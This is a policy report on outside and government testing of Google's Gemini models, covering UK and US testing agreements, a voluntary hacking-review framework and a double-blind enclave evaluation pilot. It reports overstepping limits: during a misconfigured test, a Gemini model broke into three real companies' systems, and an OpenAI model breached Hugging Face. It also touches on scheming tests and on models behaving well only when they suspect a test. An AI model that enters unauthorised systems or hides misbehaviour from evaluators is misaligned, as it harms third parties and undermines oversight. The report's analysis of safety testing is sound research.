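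On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

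The institute wrote that it expects to test other companies' frontier models "in the future", so Argon had apparently not been through this test two months after its first release. The result would be valuable because Google itself is unsure how much Argon could help attackers. But the test will become less informative as more models pass it. If Argon also breaks in every time, the institute will know that Argon is dangerous in the wrong hands, but will have to test it on a harder network to find out whether it is more dangerous than Astra.

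### What a government gets without legal power

The British government has no legal power to demand an unreleased Gemini model, despite DeepMind's presence in London, but Google has reasons to provide access voluntarily. The AI Security Institute develops its cyber tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's authority on cyber defence, so it can draw on knowledge of real attackers that few private firms have. It can warn Google about a flaw before a criminal finds it. Google can also tell customers that a government has examined its models.

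Voluntary testing can have advantages over compulsory testing. A company that wants a tester's help may explain its model, answer questions and report back on its fixes, whereas one complying with an order may provide only access to the model. The institute was testing models within months of its creation, sooner than any legislature could have made testing compulsory.

Google's offer of access works best when its interests match the institute's. Google has good reason to want a jailbreak fixed quietly, but much less reason to hand over a model when it is racing a competitor to launch, which is also when it is most likely to have cut its own testing short. The release of 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was consistent with this. The institute can't complain loudly about late access without risking the access it still has, which may be why the government told Parliament in 2025 only that it expected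 companies to keep their agreements.

The government could get more from Google without passing a law. A revised memorandum could specify how many working days before first public access the institute must receive a model, count experimental releases as public access, and have the institute publish the date it received each model once the model is out. Google could still break these terms, but the public could see that it had. The current wording is so loose that neither side could easily show that Google had fallen short.

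NDTV Profit reports that some British politicians want stricter regulation of American developers. Parliament could require companies to submit their most powerful models for testing before offering them in the UK. The main risk is that companies would launch later in Britain than elsewhere, or not at all, because the British market is much smaller than the EU's. Google would find it harder to delay or skip a British launch than most of its American rivals would, because it has a large laboratory in London and hopes to sell Gemini to the British government.

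A British law would also not have stopped the White House in September. If the US government forbade a company to share a model and the UK government required it to, the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. If it kept the model out, testers still could not examine it, but no official launch would expose the British public to an untested model.

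## How has Google worked with the US institute?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced a testing agreement with Google DeepMind on 5 May 2026, about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs. The agreement allows American officials to test Gemini models before and after release, but its text is not public. In September 2026 Google said it was giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. It didn't name the agency that received the model or announce any results.

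| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| 4 May 2026 | The New York Times reports that the Trump administration is considering more oversight of new models |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order for a voluntary testing framework |
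| Early August 2026 | The White House reports that the framework is complete |
| 30 September 2026 | Google gives Argon to trusted cyber defenders and says it is taking part in the government's process |
| 13 October 2026 | Google releases Argon more widely |

### The 20 months without an agreement

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Google had no announced agreement of this kind when it released the main models of the Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 and 3.1 generations.

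Google's May 2026 agreement with the US institute was probably its first, unless there was an earlier one that nobody announced. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the deal as a renegotiated one that builds on earlier voluntary agreements, which gives the impression that Google already had one. But a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* identified the earlier partnerships as those with Anthropic and OpenAI, and MeriTalk gives the same account.

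The government did not explain the gap when it announced the agreement. Microsoft and xAI joined on the same day as Google, so Google had not been the only large developer without an agreement.

There is little sign of informal testing in the meantime. In April 2025 Fortune asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to American evaluators, and Google didn't answer. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named the three private firms it usually uses among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. It added "and more", so the list was incomplete, but the American institute would have been an obvious one to include. OpenAI, by contrast, named CAISI as a pre-deployment tester of GPT-5 in its answers to the Future of Life Institute that year.

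CAISI may still have tested Gemini models after their release, since it doesn't need a developer's permission to use a public model, but there is no evidence that it had an unreleased one. The Seoul commitments favour sharing safety information with a company's home government, so it is a little odd that the only government body publicly known to have received Gemini models from Google in these years was British.

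### What the 2026 agreement covers

NIST's one-page announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the main source on the agreement. It describes the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI together, so readers can't tell whether Google's terms differ from the other two companies'.

| Subject | What NIST disclosed | What remains unpublished |
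|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before and after public release | How long before, and whether a preview counts as release |
| Models | Frontier AI models | Which Gemini models Google must offer, if any |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether Google has agreed to do so |
| Setting | The agreements support testing in classified environments | Which tests take place there, and on whose computers |
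| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part | Which agencies can use Gemini |
| Joint work | Targeted research and information-sharing | The research topics, and what Google must share |
| Results | Officials give regular feedback through an interagency group | Who may publish the findings, and whether Google can object |
| Duration | Nothing | When the agreement ends, and how Google could leave it |

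The line on safeguards matters most for the quality of the tests. With a model whose safeguards had been removed, CAISI would avoid the trained refusals that limited Google's paid testers. A model with "reduced" safeguards might be no better than what those testers had, and "frequently" refers to developers in general. The announcement therefore shows that CAISI can get deeper access from some companies, but not that Google provides it.

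Testing in a classified environment lets officials use secret information, such as how a hostile state's hackers work, without revealing it to Google's staff. Nextgov/FCW reports that the models "will be tested" in such environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" classified testing, which also allows CAISI to do all its testing outside classified environments.

NIST also says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. It didn't name the models. The figure seems to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests could be much smaller. The figure also provides almost no information about Gemini, because Google's agreement was new.

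The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds a way to make Gemini help with an attack, it can tell Google, and Google can decide what to do. Nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI can require a fix or delay a launch.

Companies may have commercial reasons to sign. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that for businesses choosing an AI supplier, the new agreements are "a form of political insurance". But they don't seem to offer much protection. Patience also pointed out that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, although Anthropic had worked with CAISI for much longer than Google had.

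### From safety to national security

The institute began as the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. Axios had reported that the institute was expected to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, but noted in May 2026 that it had continued to test models, including China's DeepSeek.

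CAISI's stated purpose is now narrower. It is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI, and its evaluations concern national security. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the risks CAISI focuses on include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST adds that the agreements should help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which is a reason to measure Gemini's capabilities even where nobody thinks they are dangerous.

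CAISI's national security purpose fits two of the risk areas in Google's own framework well, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but it fits harmful manipulation less well. Officials would presumably care about a foreign government using Gemini to spread propaganda, but a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to give up his savings isn't a threat to national security. Discrimination and invasions of privacy are even further from CAISI's remit. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, makes a similar complaint in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), saying that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

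A narrow remit is defensible for a small organisation. University researchers and campaign groups can test a public chatbot for discrimination without secret knowledge, but few people outside government know enough about real weapons programmes to judge whether a model's advice would work. The more serious gap is loss of control, which neither NIST's announcement nor the law firm's list mentions by name. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching its threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and a model like that could easily be a national security problem.

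AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are also hard to test well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight but can miss a serious mistake it made along the way, so evaluators need to examine every step.

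By October 2026 the institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is hard to tell from the new name which risks the institute will test for.

### How pre-release clearance became voluntary

The day before CAISI announced its agreement with Google, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI. CIO Dive attributed this to pressure from national security officials worried about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Axios described one option as "pre-clearance of new models", which suggested that companies might need the government's permission to launch a model. An official confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that an order on testing models before release was under consideration.

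The White House planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It had already invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version in private on 2 June.

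The main change was a shorter review. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. The only other notable difference that BGR, a lobbying firm, found was a new consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. BGR doesn't list a change from compulsory to voluntary review, so compulsory clearance was probably dropped before the May draft, if it was ever seriously planned.

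The final order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules it out. Nothing in the section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Instead, the order creates a voluntary process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
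2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

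The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be weeks before public release. This timing is demanding because officials would see the model before any outside customer did. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum and gives no minimum, so a company that gave the government only an afternoon would still be within its terms.

CAISI has a supporting role under the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency are in charge, and they consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework was ready by its August deadline. The framework covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered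 frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreement.

PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger, US-led testing body in July 2026. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that he has since stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind. His departure from that role leaves some doubt about how hard Google will push for the idea.

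### Early access to Gemini 4 Argon

Argon was Google's first new flagship model after its agreement with CAISI. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but cancelled it. When Google announced Argon on 30 September, it said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express that it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access".

This most likely refers to the framework under the June order, because that is the government's process for access before release. If so, the NSA or another security agency may have led the tests, with or without CAISI. Google could instead have supplied Argon under its CAISI agreement, or under both arrangements. Which arrangement applied matters because the framework covers only hacking, while Google's own report also raised concerns about biological weapons. Google didn't say whether the NSA had designated Argon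 a covered frontier model.

The timing is just as unclear. Google gave Argon to its trusted cyber defenders on 30 September. If they count as "trusted partners" under the order, the government should have had access first, and a full 30 days of access would have begun on 31 August. But Google described its participation in the present tense that same day. Officials may have had Argon for weeks and still been working on it, or they may have received it at about the same time as the rest of the first group, 13 days before the wider release.

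Google's cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend two public models in June, and The Indian Express describes Google as keen to avoid a similar standoff. Google hasn't given that as its reason. It also had an ordinary incentive to cooperate, since a company launching a model that is good at hacking would want to learn of any serious problem before its customers do.

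CAISI has not published any findings about Argon, and coverage of the model's launch didn't include any American findings. The headings of Google's safety report don't mention any either. Britain's AI minister confirmed that the UK institute was testing Argon and said it was working with the US government, The Indian Express reported, but he gave no results. The wider release on 13 October shows that Google was satisfied with Argon's safeguards, but not whether American officials were.

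### Should the government publish what it finds?

The best argument for confidential testing is that government evaluators know things that nobody else does. An expert with access to classified intelligence can recognise that a harmless-looking answer from Gemini supplies a step that a foreign weapons programme has struggled with. Publishing that finding would help the programme find the answer. CAISI also doesn't need Google's business, unlike a private testing firm that hopes for another contract. And a company is more likely to share an unreleased model, particularly one without safeguards, if it trusts the testers not to embarrass it.

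Secrecy also keeps the tests useful. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). A government can avoid this by using its own unpublished questions. Google hides some test prompts from its own developers for much the same reason.

Although the institute has no commercial interest, it may not be independent. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its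 British counterpart's funding. It has also had trouble keeping a director. One served for a few days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

The institute has stopped releasing its research, according to the Associated Press, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer published reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Without published results, the public can't tell whether Gemini passed a thorough test, a brief test found nothing, or Google ignored an alarming result.

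The last possibility is the strongest argument for publishing something. Under the June order the government can't block a launch, so a company's main reason to respond to a bad result is that others might hear about it. Confidentiality removes much of that pressure, but not all of it, because the government suspended Anthropic's models and could presumably do the same to Google's. But the public would then have to trust officials to act on evidence it never sees, when those officials also want American AI companies to stay ahead of China's.

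Testers can publish results without releasing everything. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American and British institutes released an overview of their joint tests of o1 in December 2024, along with a longer technical report. Scale took a similar approach with a new chemistry test it developed with the renamed American institute. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps the data private. It still published overall results for about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and reported that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

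The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. A detailed account of how Gemini helped with a cyberattack might help someone carry one out, a risk that crash data doesn't pose. But car buyers mostly use safety ratings, which reveal very little. For Argon, the government could similarly publish the dates of its tests, the subjects they covered and whether it still had serious concerns when Google released the model. That information would probably be of no use to a foreign weapons programme.

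## Can outsiders test a secret model without leaks or accidents?

Leaks look easier to prevent than accidents. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners showed that outsiders can test a Gemini model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions, though the model they used was small and had been public for a year. In May 2026, a Gemini model taking a hacking test entered the systems of three real companies because the firm running the test had mistakenly left internet access on.

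### Why neither side wants to hand over its secrets

Outside testers usually reach a proprietary model through its owner's servers, so the owner receives their questions in readable form. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an honest company could accidentally train on those questions. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models, and other work showing that such leaks inflate scores. Google says it doesn't log its paid testers' questions, but the testers have to take its word for this.

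Alternatively, the developer could give the tester the weights. Google would then risk losing an asset that was very expensive to create, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unprotected weights in order to keep a test secret.

The partners brought the weights and the questions together in a place that neither side can look into. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026, ran one test, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

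### How the sealed environment works

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment that the chip itself seals off. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's working memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so even the company that owns the data centre can't read the contents.

The chip also produces a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the enclave's software. It signs the hash with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. A tester can compare the signed hash with the one that the agreed software should produce, and send its questions only if the two match.

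An enclave can protect one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two parties from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the difference with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short public program, check that the enclave is running it, enter their balances and see only the answer. An AI test is harder because each side also brings code that contains trade secrets. The proposed design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

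The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester prepares its questions and grading code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This side gets one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks it.
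4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange a mock model and mock questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including confirmation that any hidden parts keep to the approved list, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

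Before the pilot, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had built a prototype for confidential audits in sealed hardware, described in *Attestable Audits*. Anthropic and the UK institute had also tried PySyft in 2024. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that they used a public model and public questions, so neither risked exposing a secret.

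### What the pilot tested and found

Google chose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, which had been generally available since July 2025. As of June 2025, Google had not sent any Flash model to outside safety testers, so the pilot at least covered a part of the Gemini range that Google's paid programme had skipped.

AVERI drew its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private questions, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

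The partners didn't publish a score for either test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of AI governance news, AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report containing written observations and some small-scale figures. The public therefore learned that the method works but not how safe Flash-Lite is.

AVERI had more control than Google's paid testers, whose findings Google rates for severity. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free model access from Google DeepMind and other developers.

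### How far the protection goes

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This fairly describes how the system should work, but the pilot did not implement the full design, as Trask and colleagues admit.

Google's engineers would have needed too long to rewrite Flash-Lite using only public software components, so some proprietary code stayed in the enclave without AVERI being able to inspect it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild one layer of the system from its source code to confirm the hash. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

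The last point matters because Google was the cloud company, owned the model and was part of the verification process. An enclave is supposed to protect customers who don't trust the cloud company, assuming that company doesn't collude with the chip manufacturer. The pilot protects AVERI well against accidental leaks, which are probably more common, but less well against deliberate cheating by Google. Google would have had to go to a lot of trouble, though, to steal questions used to test an old, cheap model.

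Keeping test questions secret also doesn't guarantee that they're good. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the benchmark hasn't found critical weaknesses. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, so they may not resemble what a real attacker would type. Both test sets consisted of requests for harmful content, so they tested Flash-Lite's safeguards more than its capabilities.

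Google can't fix a dangerous answer without knowing roughly what the question was, so even a tester that keeps its questions secret would have to share some of them with Google after each test.

### Could Google use it before a release?

The method doesn't require the model to be public, but the pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of them. Google mostly gives outsiders its largest models, so the method doesn't yet suit the models that matter most for outside testing.

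The second obstacle is the work of legal agreements and code review, which is a much greater burden than the encryption. The encryption should slow computing by less than 5%, according to measurements by the chip maker Nvidia that the pilot's report cites. The legal and review work is tolerable for a year-old model, but not for a new one that testers can use for only two or three weeks. Google and its regular testers could settle the terms and review most of the code in advance, then load the new weights when they are ready.

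If this worked, testers might also get deeper access than they have now. In an enclave, they could run an approved program on the model's internal activations and take away only the results. This would appeal to government testers because they could ask questions based on classified information without showing Google the questions.

Hacking tests are a poor fit for the current design, because the model has to act on other computers as well as answer questions. The tester would have to put those computers inside the sealed environment or open a carefully limited connection to them. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with its own test software. This might help against a model that breaks its restrictions, but a signed hash only confirms that the agreed software is running, so it would not reveal a fault in the set-up the two sides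 agreed on.

### Gemini enters three real companies

In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli security firm, had a faulty set-up when it gave a Gemini model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a piece of information from a target. The target was a fictional company in a simulated environment that was supposed to have no connection to the internet.

But the internet connection was on, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In one run, Gemini got into one of the real company's systems. In two others, it searched the web for the name and ended up in other companies' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, describes the techniques as basic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models also got into outside systems during Irregular's tests, according to the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*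 (2026).

Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it detected that it had reached a real company. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it took no information. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a person or an automatic filter stepped in, so the model's own judgement seems to have been the last safeguard. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from Google, which hasn't published the transcripts that would show how long Gemini spent inside each system and what made it stop.

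Google told the Wall Street Journal that it didn't consider Gemini's break-ins misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. That is reasonable if Gemini believed the systems were part of the exercise, as Google says it did. But human security testers normally check a list of systems they have permission to attack before they break in, whereas Gemini identified its mistake only afterwards. Models that spend much of their training in simulated companies may learn to treat any company as simulated.

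### Who knew, and when

Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, about two months after they happened. By then it had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into the software company Hugging Face, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report of a Guardian story. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson told reporters it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google hasn't named the companies or said when it contacted them.

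The public found out on 18 September, when Google confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google had thought public disclosure unnecessary because the companies suffered no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives another reason, that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended. The model may have behaved as Google intended when it stopped, but the barrier between the test and the internet had failed, and Google didn't know for two months. Other testers could have learned from that failure without the victims' names.

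Google also hasn't identified the model, except to say that it wasn't the company's latest. Sabin describes the exercise as routine pre-deployment testing, but without the model's name, outsiders can't tell which release the test was for or whether the model was already public.

Irregular wasn't one of the three firms Google had named to the Future of Life Institute as outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, called it "our training partner" in a statement quoted by TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular may therefore have worked for Google under different terms from the paid safety testers.

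### What Google and Irregular changed

Neither company has published much about its fixes. Adkins said that Google had worked with Irregular to change the firm's testing processes. Irregular said in September that it had resolved all known problems weeks earlier and was developing safer ways to run tests.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a fuller explanation in November. He blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and said that staff hadn't set up the isolation controls as intended. He called the fix straightforward and said the firm had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He probably meant the day the firm discovered the fault, not the day of the Gemini incidents, since Irregular didn't tell Google about those until July.

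Lahav's main point was that the models hadn't defeated any safeguards, because the safeguards weren't in place. If he is right, better checks before each test would prevent most repeats. It would take minutes to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the model starts, and to search for every invented company name to make sure no real company uses it.

They wouldn't be enough against a model that can break through a properly closed barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone. The company now also monitors its models' actions and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its test environments.

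### The most useful tests are the riskiest

A hacking test is most informative when the targets are realistic, the safeguards are off and the model gets many attempts. Each of these conditions also makes an accident more likely or more serious.

Realistic test environments are hard to provide safely. An outside firm with three weeks of access can't build anything like the UK institute's Zero Energy network from scratch, but the internet is already available and realistic. Lahav and the UK institute are among those who argue that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. OpenAI, by contrast, now thinks it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. The two positions are compatible, since a short, supervised test is easier to control than months of training. But controlled access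 would have to mean that the model can reach only a list of permitted addresses and that someone monitors the test.

A helpful-only model, with its safeguards removed, might lack whatever made Gemini stop when it reached a real company. The May incidents therefore give Google a legitimate reason to withhold such models from outside testers, at least for hacking tests. That reason is much weaker for a written chemistry test, where the model can't act on anything.

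Rare accidents become likely when a test is repeated many times. If a model gets into a real system in one run out of 1,000, a tester who makes 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of at least one accident. The tester needs thousands of runs to find rare but dangerous abilities, so it makes more sense to spend money on containment than to cut the number of runs.

Secrecy can also make containment harder, because a developer that keeps no logs may not notice when a test goes wrong. Google could monitor only which addresses the model connects to, and cut off any run that contacts an unapproved one.

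### Who should answer for a contractor's test?

The simplest view is that Irregular should be responsible for the accident, because it built the environment, left the connection on, and was in the best position to prevent what happened. Making Google responsible for everything a tester does could also damage the tester's independence, since Google would want to approve each step and watch every run.

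But Google supplied the model, chose the firm and wanted the results. If it could pass all the blame to a contractor, it would have less reason to check the contractor's work, and the riskiest tests would tend to go to whichever firm had the least to lose. Responsibility for the set-up may have been unclear from the start. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own idea of how the tests would run.

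The three companies never agreed to the test, and might not have known whom to complain to if nobody had told them. Under the fairest arrangement, Google would notify them quickly and pay for any damage, and could then recover the money from Irregular if the contract put Irregular at fault. The contract should also name the person who confirms before each run that the environment is closed, and require the tester to report an accident within days.

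Existing law may already cover part of this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies can face for rogue agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Civil claims seem to fit what happened in May better, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and apparently nobody at either company intended this. But a victim that lost nothing would have little to claim, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage near misses.

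An outside investigation would do more to prevent another incident. METR examined the Hugging Face incident and has been looking into Anthropic's incidents, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Google has not mentioned a similar review in its reported statements on the Gemini incidents.

Heavy liability could also reduce outside testing. Irregular has raised $80 million and could presumably buy insurance, but a nonprofit like AVERI that works without pay would struggle to cover the cost of a serious breach. If every tester had to accept unlimited liability, only large firms would take the work, and those are the firms most likely to have other business with Google. It would be better for Google to pay for any damage from tests run to an agreed standard, and for testers to pay when they ignore it. But Google can't dictate how a government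 institute runs its tests, so it shouldn't have to pay for the institute's mistakes.

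## How does Google's outside testing compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's?

OpenAI names more outside testers than Google does and gives some of them deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic both let testers publish findings about unreleased models after a company review, whereas Google reports publishing only its own summaries. Google and OpenAI give testers similar amounts of time, with the longest test at each company lasting two to three weeks. Anthropic has disclosed too little about its ordinary tests to rank it on access or time, but in October 2026 it let a team of outside evaluators start work inside the company. OpenAI has promised to do the same, but no such promise from Google is known.

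The best like-for-like evidence is in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which covers developments up to 3 June 2026. It compares the models the institute treated as each company's flagship. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but only selected organisations could use it.

| Point of comparison | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
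|---|---|---|---|
| Private testers named | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | None | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Governments named | CAISI and UK AISI | UK AISI | None |
| Areas outsiders tested | Cyber, biology, chemistry, deception, safeguards | Cyber, misalignment | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only or base model | Not disclosed, though UK AISI saw the full chain of thought | Filters off, trained refusals in place |
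| Longest continuous access | More than two weeks, up to three | Not disclosed | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Versions tested | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Pre-release checkpoints | Not disclosed |
| Pay | Offered to all, though some decline | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Who publishes pre-release findings | Testers after company review, or OpenAI; some stay private | Testers after company review, or Anthropic | Google |
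| Timing against internal use | Finished after broad internal use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Access, money and subjects

Access to a helpful-only model is the most important difference, because testers don't have to work out whether the model refused to answer or didn't know the answer. Outside researchers tested versions of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals on cyber and biology, and OpenAI also switched off its content filters for the biology tests.

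OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the chains of thought of its monitoring models. Real attackers have none of this, so they might need months of trial and error to find a weakness that a tester with this access can find in three weeks.

Apollo Research has tested models from all three companies. OpenAI names Apollo in the GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI's counterpart to a model card) and quotes Apollo's conclusion. Apollo found no evidence that the version it tested was substantially more likely than the baseline models to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Google published a more worrying finding on deception by Gemini 3 Pro but didn't name the tester, so readers don't know whom to ask about it.

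OpenAI is also more specific than Google about its financial ties to testers. It told the institute that CAISI, UK AISI and METR have no financial ties to OpenAI and no material commercial dependence on it. It didn't claim this for Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities. Those three may therefore have more to lose by displeasing OpenAI. Google gave a general assurance that covers all its testers but is less informative.

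Google's outside testing covers a wider range of subjects. Google reported outside testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro for harmful manipulation, while the index records no manipulation tests of GPT-5.5 by OpenAI or anyone else. Anthropic ran its own manipulation tests on Opus 4.7, but it named no outside tester for biological or chemical weapons risks in that model, which is a serious gap if there was none.

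Anthropic's brief survey answer on its outside testers listed "UK AISI - cyber" and pointed to its system cards, which describe the work more fully. UK AISI tested one unreleased checkpoint of Opus 4.7 for hacking ability. It also looked for signs of misalignment in an unreleased checkpoint, with the model's reasoning switched on and then off. With the full chain of thought, the testers could check whether the model was behaving well only because it suspected a test.

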